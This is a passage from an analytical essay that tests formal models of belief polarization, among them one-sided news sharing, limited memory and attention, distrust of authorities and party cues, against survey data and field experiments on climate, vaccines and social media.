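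## Do the models explain polarization in society?

The experiments described so far lasted from a few minutes to a few weeks. Political disagreements take decades to develop, and the people involved choose their own news, talk to one another and belong to parties. A model that works for two jurors or two doctors may therefore explain little of the polarization that pollsters find.

### What needs explaining

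In 1997, the polling company Gallup found that 46 per cent of Democrats and 46 per cent of Republicans thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2021, 82 per cent of Democrats thought so and only 29 per cent of Republicans. *Learning from Shared News* (Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti, 2022) uses these figures to test its model. The figures may not show belief polarization in the strict sense, even though the two groups moved in opposite directions while the evidence was public. Gallup asked different people each time, and people can change parties. If some believers had become Democrats and some doubters Republicans, a gap would have opened without anyone changing their mind about the climate.

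Climate change is an extreme case of a wider pattern. Danenberg cites a 2023 Gallup study of 24 issues, which found that the gap between the parties had widened or persisted on all of them. Since the 1970s, politicians, judges and media figures have grown further apart, and their views on one issue have become a better guide to their views on others. A legislator's position on the economy was a much better guide to their position on affirmative action in the 1990s than to their position on civil rights in the 1960s.

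Most Americans believe that the disagreement extends to facts. In a Pew Research Center survey in March 2025, 80 per cent said that Republican and Democratic voters cannot agree on basic facts (Shearer 2025, *Most Americans say Republican and Democratic voters cannot agree on basic facts*). In 2016, 81 per cent said the same about supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. Of those who saw such a disagreement in 2025, 67 per cent thought a major reason was that the two sides interpret the same information differently, and 53 per cent that they get different information. Forty per cent gave both reasons. Danenberg treats the 67 per cent as a share of all Americans, but it is only about 54 per cent of them. These answers are also only opinions about the cause of the disagreement, and they may be wrong.

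Some disagreement about facts may not be sincere. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) paid some people for correct answers to factual questions on which the parties usually differ, and also paid them a little for admitting they did not know. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers shrank sharply, so many people had apparently been using their answers to support their party.

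Hostility between the parties is a separate matter, because disliking someone is not a belief about facts. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2024) compared hostility in twelve wealthy countries over four decades. It grew fastest in the United States, grew more slowly in five other countries, and fell in six.

These differences are a problem for any explanation that relies only on how human minds work. Swedes presumably forget arguments much as Americans do, and Americans' memories were no better in 1975 than they are now. If limited memory or attention helps explain the trend, something else must have changed, such as the information people receive or the people they talk to.

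Singer and colleagues' model and both of Haghtalab and colleagues' models also have trouble explaining issue alignment, because the people in them form beliefs about one subject at a time. Suppose 50 jurors discuss two unrelated cases and split evenly over each. Knowing a juror's side in the first case would not help anyone guess their side in the second, so there would be four groups of similar size instead of two camps. A model would need something that connects the cases to produce two camps, such as a party or a source that some jurors trust on both.

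### Does more information drive people apart?

In Singer and colleagues' model and Haghtalab and colleagues' first model, more information can deepen a split. In Haghtalab and colleagues' second model, which cases people see matters more than how many they see.

One field experiment supports the idea that more information divides people. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The users who did so knew less about the news afterward, and their views on policy became less polarized. But when a team that included many of the same researchers repeated the experiment on a larger scale before the 2020 election, the effects on polarization were close to zero.

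Other experiments changed whose opinions people saw. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to follow an automated account for a month. It reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organizations on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative one became slightly more liberal, but that change could have been due to chance.

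Haghtalab and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people can polarize when they learn from the same source, but the experiment fits their models poorly. If Gina receives more of Hugo's records, she either keeps her view or adopts his, so she cannot become more opposed to his. Singer and colleagues' jurors cannot react this way either. When a coherence-minded juror hears a reason against her view, she forgets it, keeps it and forgets a weaker reason against her view, or changes sides. Her balance either stays the same or moves towards the side the new reason supports.

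The model of Cara and Dan can produce the result, because Dan took a denial from an unreliable news site as evidence for the rumour. A Republican who thinks that Democratic politicians are usually wrong could respond to their messages in the same way. But the messages may also have just annoyed people. Bail and colleagues measured opinions on policy, which depend on values as well as facts, so we cannot use the experiment to distinguish these explanations.

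Later experiments have mostly not found that people move away from the views they see. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. News from the other side made people less hostile to the other party but had no detectable effect on their political opinions. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced the content that about 23,000 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third for three months around the 2020 election. This had no measurable effect on how extreme users' ideology was, how they felt about the other party, or whether they believed false claims.

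Danenberg takes Nyhan and colleagues' result as evidence against the popular theory that echo chambers cause polarization. The result is weaker evidence against the formal models, because in most of them an established belief is hard to shift. Once Nick's balance had reached −5.5, hearing somewhat fewer arguments for innocence would not have changed what he remembered. Gina would keep her verdict if her share of Hugo's records rose from 30 to 45 per cent. To find out whether one-sided news creates opposed beliefs, researchers would have to start with people who had not yet made up their minds.

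The best evidence that the choice of cases matters comes from an experiment on television viewers. Broockman and Kalla, in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, recruited regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative channel, and paid some of them to watch CNN instead for a month in 2020. The two channels covered different stories and took different sides. Although most of the viewers who switched were strong partisans, they changed some of their factual beliefs, their opinions of politicians and their views on which issues were important. This resembles what Haghtalab and colleagues would expect if people had learned to pay attention to different features. But the experiment doesn't show that anyone was near the limit of what they could keep track of, and simpler theories also predict that people learn from the news they watch.

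Feelings about the other party may be easier to change than opinions. In 2025, Piccardi and colleagues reported an experiment with 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 presidential campaign. For ten days, they moved hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds. Seeing fewer of these posts made people warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them colder by about as much. None of the models in which people weigh reasons or fit rules to past cases explains these changes in feeling.

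### Does personal experience shape political beliefs?

The models of private experience apply only if people have lived through different things and rely on those experiences even when better information is available. Economists have good evidence that they do. Malmendier and Nagel (2016), in *Learning from Inflation Experiences*, analysed decades of surveys in which Americans predicted inflation. People gave extra weight to the inflation they had lived through, although the figures for earlier years were public. Young and old therefore disagreed most when inflation had changed sharply. In the 1970s, for example, high inflation made up most of what young adults remembered but only a small part of what their parents remembered.

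This is quite like Gina keeping slightly more of her own records than of Hugo's, except that people were predicting a number, so they could disagree by degrees. Their disagreement also shrank when inflation settled down and both generations went through the same years, whereas Gina and Hugo's would last forever if the mixture never changed.

Experience also affects beliefs that are closer to politics. *Growing Up in a Recession* (Giuliano and Spilimbergo, 2014) found that Americans who had lived through a recession as young adults were more likely to believe that success depends on luck rather than effort, and to favour redistributing income. The effect lasted for years. *Turning Personal Experience into Political Attitudes* (Egan and Mullin, 2012) compared people's belief in global warming with recent local weather. For every three degrees Fahrenheit that the past week was warmer than normal,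 people were about one percentage point more likely to say there was solid evidence of warming.

The weather is a useful test because nobody chooses it, but its effect is tiny next to the 53-point gap between the parties in 2021. Recessions and inflation divide generations more than parties. A Republican and a Democrat born in the same town in the same year have lived through the same recessions and heatwaves. If experience explains why they disagree, it must be experience that differs between parties, such as what they have heard from family, friends and the news. But most of that is other people's opinion, so the explanation depends on how opinions spread.

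### Are vaccine beliefs still an exception?

Haghtalab and colleagues claimed that opinion on vaccines does not follow party lines. They based this on a 2017 article, which reported that people who were more political, in either direction, were more likely to think vaccines were unsafe.

Americans' views of vaccines now differ clearly by party. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,111 adults in October 2025 for *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (2025). In January 2026, KFF (2026), a health-policy research organization, asked 1,426 adults about three vaccines that the government had just removed from its routine schedule for children. In October 2026, Gallup asked whether vaccines are more dangerous than the diseases they prevent, and Walker's *Vaccine Hesitancy Drops, but Remains High Due to GOP Anti-Vaxxers* (2026) gives the answers by party.

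| Belief | Democrats | Republicans | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccines are safe for children | 79% | 28% | KFF |
| Flu vaccines are safe for children | 82% | 52% | KFF |
| Hepatitis B vaccines are safe for children | 85% | 61% | KFF |
| The benefits of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine outweigh its risks | 92% | 78% | Pew |
| The schedule of childhood vaccines is safe (extremely or very confident) | 71% | 32% | Pew |
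| Vaccines are not more dangerous than the diseases they prevent | 93% | 61% | Gallup |

The parties still mostly agree about the oldest vaccines. According to KFF, at least eight in ten people in each party are confident that the MMR and polio vaccines are safe. The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. When KFF and the *Washington Post* surveyed parents in 2025, large majorities in both parties supported requiring these vaccines in public schools, with some exceptions. When Pew asked adults whether healthy children should have to get the MMR vaccine to attend public school, only 52 per cent of Republicans agreed.

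That figure fell from 79 per cent in 2019 to 57 per cent in 2023, while Democrats' support hardly changed. The share of Republicans who said the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks fell less, from 91 per cent in 2016 to 78 per cent in 2025. Much of the new division is therefore about whether the government should require vaccination, which is partly a question of values.

Americans as a whole have also become less enthusiastic about childhood vaccination. *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up* (Brenan, 2026) reports that 72 per cent of those surveyed said it was extremely or very important for parents to vaccinate their children, slightly more than in 2024 (69 per cent) but well below 2019 (84 per cent) and 2001 (94 per cent).

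Haghtalab and colleagues may have been right in 2017 that views on vaccines didn't divide along party lines, since nine in ten Republicans then approved of the MMR vaccine. But their first model doesn't explain what happened next, because in it people who already disagree keep their original views. Republicans and Democrats largely agreed about measles vaccination at first, and then one group changed its views. The second model could better explain this change, because the pandemic might have taught some people to judge medical advice by asking who benefits from it. Haghtalab and colleagues would still have to explain why so many people in the same party learned the same lesson.

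### Sharing only one side of the news

Bowen and colleagues explain how people could become divided even if all the original news were unbiased and nobody invented anything. Their explanation requires that some people share only the news that supports their side, and that their friends underestimate how much they are holding back. Experiments have found both tendencies, so this model depends less than most on untested assumptions.

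Suppose Yara and Zack want to know whether a new bypass has reduced traffic in their town. Each gets all their news from ten friends, and each week every friend finds one article, which has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Yara's friends share an article only if it concludes that the bypass has worked, and Zack's share one only if it concludes the opposite. In fact, the bypass has not worked. In a typical week, Yara's friends find four articles in favour and six against, so she sees the four in favour and hears nothing from the other six friends.

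Each article she sees multiplies her odds that the bypass has worked by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. How she should interpret the silence depends on how often she thinks her friends find articles.

| How often Yara thinks each friend finds an article | Likelihood ratio from each silent friend | Combined ratio for the week |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Nine weeks in ten | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Every other week | 0.88 | 2.3 |
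| Almost never | 1.00 | 5.1 |

If Yara knows that her friends find an article every week, she can work out that six of them are hiding bad news, and she moves towards the truth, so one-sided sharing does no lasting harm to someone who understands it. But if she thinks they find one only every other week, her odds in favour of something false more than double each week. If Zack makes the same mistake, his odds for the same false claim fall to about a seventh of their previous value each week, and he quickly becomes sure of the truth. More news of the same kind will make both of them more certain.

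The quality of the news matters as much as the misunderstanding. With the small mistake in the second row of the table, Yara would be misled in the long run only if articles were right less than about 55 per cent of the time. Bowen and colleagues prove that, however small such a mistake is, one-sided friends can mislead a person permanently if the news is poor enough. If the numbers of a person's one-sided and open-minded friends increase in the same proportion, the risk of being misled goes up.

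Better information can even increase polarization for a while. If nearly everyone in a town is wrong about the bypass, slightly better articles will correct some of them and leave the town evenly divided. Further improvement then corrects the rest.

Bowen and colleagues think news aggregators could help by summarizing several articles at once. If three articles are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority of them is right about 65 per cent of the time. For Yara, who thinks her friends find something every other week, each summary would have to cover 13 articles, making it right 77 per cent of the time, before she started moving towards the truth. She would get less information in total but would no longer be misled.

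The model reproduces the main features of Gallup's climate figures when misunderstandings are modest and circles of friends are slightly unbalanced. Bowen and colleagues also reproduce the trend's acceleration around 2011 by enlarging the circles to represent the growth of social media. This shows that one-sided sharing could have had a large enough effect to produce the trend, but not that it did. They say that many forces were probably at work and that their theory doesn't cover hostility between parties.

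Nyhan and colleagues' experiment is some evidence against this explanation, because making people's news less one-sided should have reduced their disagreement or at least slowed its growth. But three months may have been too short, and a circle of friends can still be unbalanced after losing a third of its like-minded content. Bowen and colleagues also cite research that complicates the story about social media. It found that polarization was greatest among the groups of Americans least likely to use the internet. They suggest that such people may have smaller but more one-sided circles.

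### Why denials may not settle an argument

*How rational inference about authority debunking can curtail, sustain, or spread belief polarization* (Radkani, Landau-Wells and Saxe, 2024) models what happens when an authority tries to end a disagreement by denying a claim. The people in the model are Bayesians who consider both whether the claim is false and whether the authority denied it because it cares about the truth or because it favours one side. In simulations with many different starting beliefs, people stayed divided more often than they came to agree. Many who began with the same opinion of the authority ended up with opposed opinions of it.

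In a simplified example, Yara is now 80 per cent sure that the bypass has worked, while Zack thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance. Both think the town's traffic office is equally likely to be honest, in which case it tells the truth, or dishonest, in which case it denies everything. The office announces that the bypass has not worked. It then denies a rumour that a bridge is unsafe, which Yara and Zack had both thought was 50 per cent likely to be true.

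| | Yara before | Yara after | Zack before | Zack after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bypass has worked | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| The office is honest (after the first denial) | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| The bridge is unsafe | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Yara and Zack both move towards what the office said about the bypass, as people usually did in the experiments with shared evidence. But Yara becomes much more suspicious of the office, because it contradicted something she had good reason to believe. When the office makes a statement about the bridge, she gives it less weight than Zack does, so they now disagree about the bridge too, though they had agreed about it before. Cara and Dan needed different experience of a news site's accuracy to disagree about its reports, whereas an earlier disagreement was enough for Yara and Zack.

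Vaccine opinion has changed roughly as this model predicts. The gap between the parties is largest for COVID-19 vaccines, over which Americans argued most, and smallest for the old ones. Republicans also have a lower opinion of the scientists. In Pew's survey, 35 per cent of Republicans and 66 per cent of Democrats said the best available evidence influences medical scientists' findings on childhood vaccines most of the time. For drug companies' interests, the figures were 45 and 22 per cent. Since 2016, the share of Republicans who thought scientists were usually guided by the evidence had fallen by 13 points, and the share who thought they were usually guided by concern for children had fallen by 18.

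However, surveys taken years apart can't show whether people turned against vaccines because they distrusted scientists, or came to distrust scientists who recommended vaccines they had already rejected. What politicians were saying could also have caused both the distrust and the rejection.

### Following the party

The simplest rival explanation is that people adopt the views of their party's leaders. Barber and Pope (2019), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, told some Americans that Donald Trump supported a liberal position on an issue and others that he supported a conservative one. He had taken both sides of these issues, so neither statement was a lie. Many Republicans moved toward the position they were told he supported, especially those who knew little about politics.

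Party cues explain several things that the other models leave out. The same leaders talk about guns, taxes and vaccines, so their followers' views on these subjects become correlated. Countries have different parties, and parties change their positions, so polarization can grow in one place and fall in another. A change in what leaders say could also explain why one party's view of the MMR vaccine changed and the other's did not. KFF notes that President Trump recently signed an executive order calling for changes to childhood vaccination, including splitting the MMR vaccine into three separate ones. This may provide a new test, because if cues are powerful, Republicans' confidence in the combined vaccine should fall further, even though no new evidence about it has appeared.

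Following a party can be rational. Someone with little time for politics may reasonably trust people who share their values, and a Bayesian would treat a trusted leader's opinion as evidence. Motivated reasoning would be harder to defend, but observers would find it hard to distinguish from this kind of trust, because both lead people to agree with their party.

The 2018 Senate hearing on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court illustrates the difficulty. Freeborn and colleagues begin their paper with polls about whether people believed Kavanaugh or Christine Blasey Ford, who had accused him of sexual assault. Before the two testified, 32 per cent believed Ford, 26 per cent believed Kavanaugh and 42 per cent were unsure. Days later, 45 per cent believed Ford, 33 per cent believed Kavanaugh and 22 per cent were unsure. By then, 73 per cent of Democrats believed Ford and 74 per cent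 of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. Freeborn and colleagues suggest that rational people with different background beliefs might have drawn opposite conclusions from the same testimony. But viewers also heard what their party's senators and favourite commentators made of it, and many wanted one side to win.

### What persuades people in online debates?

Freeborn and colleagues' main evidence comes from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Someone who changes their mind awards a badge to the comment that persuaded them. The researchers analysed 3,051 of these discussions, using language models to label the methods of persuasion in each comment and to predict whether the original poster would award a badge.

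Comments that conceded a point, offered a compromise or showed empathy were more likely to succeed. Comments that attacked the other person's assumptions or changed the subject were less likely to succeed, and those that relied on logic and evidence also did slightly worse than others. Freeborn and colleagues think a direct attack brings in the background beliefs on which people differ, while a concession first brings those beliefs closer together.

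The data do not favour this explanation over its rivals. Kopecky's simulated debaters also came together more when they argued from the other person's premises, even though they had no background beliefs about sources. If people resist arguments out of pride, concessions would also be expected to work. Nor can the study detect whether people became surer of their original view, which a model of polarization has to explain. A badge shows that someone was persuaded, but the lack of one could mean that they did not move, moved a little, or became surer.

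The results have other weaknesses. The people who post on this forum have asked to be challenged, unlike most partisans. Language models did most of the labelling, with limited checking by people. A commenter may also concede a point because the discussion is already going well, in which case the concession did not cause the change of mind.

### Why a good fit proves little

Models of polarization fit opinion surveys too easily. Suppose we treat the share of each party that believed in the effects of global warming as the probability a typical member gave to them. Between 1997 and 2021, the typical Democrat's probability rose from 0.46 to 0.82, which multiplies the odds by about 5.3. The typical Republican's fell from 0.46 to 0.29, which multiplies them by about 0.48. A single report could have caused both changes, with both groups following Bayes' rule exactly, if Democrats expected its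 source to be right 84 per cent of the time and Republicans expected 32 per cent.

Nobody thinks this is what happened. But anyone who can choose people's priors after seeing the results can explain any other pair of numbers in a similar way, including numbers that show the parties converging. Models of one-sided sharing, forgetting and party cues can also fit the same figures, given suitable settings. Economists call this an identification problem. Several causes would produce the same data, so researchers cannot tell from the data which one was at work.

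Danenberg's model can be tested because it rules out lasting divergence on combinations of issues. He points out that surveys usually ask about one issue at a time. Pollsters could instead ask people how likely it is that conservative policies are best on both the economy and immigration, and track the answers over time. If liberals became permanently less confident of this and conservatives more confident, while both learned from the same public evidence, his kind of Bayesian model would be wrong.

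Another way is to compare what would widen or narrow the disagreement on each account.

| Explanation | What should widen the gap | What should narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence-minded forgetting (Singer and colleagues) | Hearing more reasons | Keeping a written list of reasons on both sides |
| Unevenly shared experience (Haghtalab and colleagues) | More experience in the same uneven mixture | An even mixture |
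| Limited attention (Haghtalab and colleagues) | A subject with more features of similar importance than people can track | Showing everyone slightly more of some cases |
| One-sided sharing (Bowen and colleagues) | More one-sided friends | Better news, or knowing what friends hold back |
| Suspicion of authorities (Radkani and colleagues) | More denials from an authority that one side distrusts | Proof that the authority is honest |
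| Party cues | Leaders taking opposite sides | Leaders agreeing |

Most field experiments have changed only how much news people get or which side it comes from, and several of these explanations predict similar effects from those changes. Researchers could learn more by changing something that matters in only one explanation. For example, they could tell people how many articles their friends had read and not shared, or give some people a written record of the arguments they had heard. Existing surveys could also provide a first test of the explanation based on distrust. If it is right, Republicans and Democrats who agree that medical scientists usually follow the evidence should have similar views of vaccines. If party still makes a large difference among people who trust scientists equally, distrust cannot be the whole explanation.

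Even a successful test would establish only that a mechanism operates in some cases. Proofs that rational people can polarize refute the claim that polarization always involves bad reasoning, because one counterexample is enough. To show that polarization usually does not involve bad reasoning, researchers would need to know how often people meet the conditions the proofs assume. They would have to follow the same people for years, recording what they saw, whom they trusted and what they remembered, as well as what they believed.
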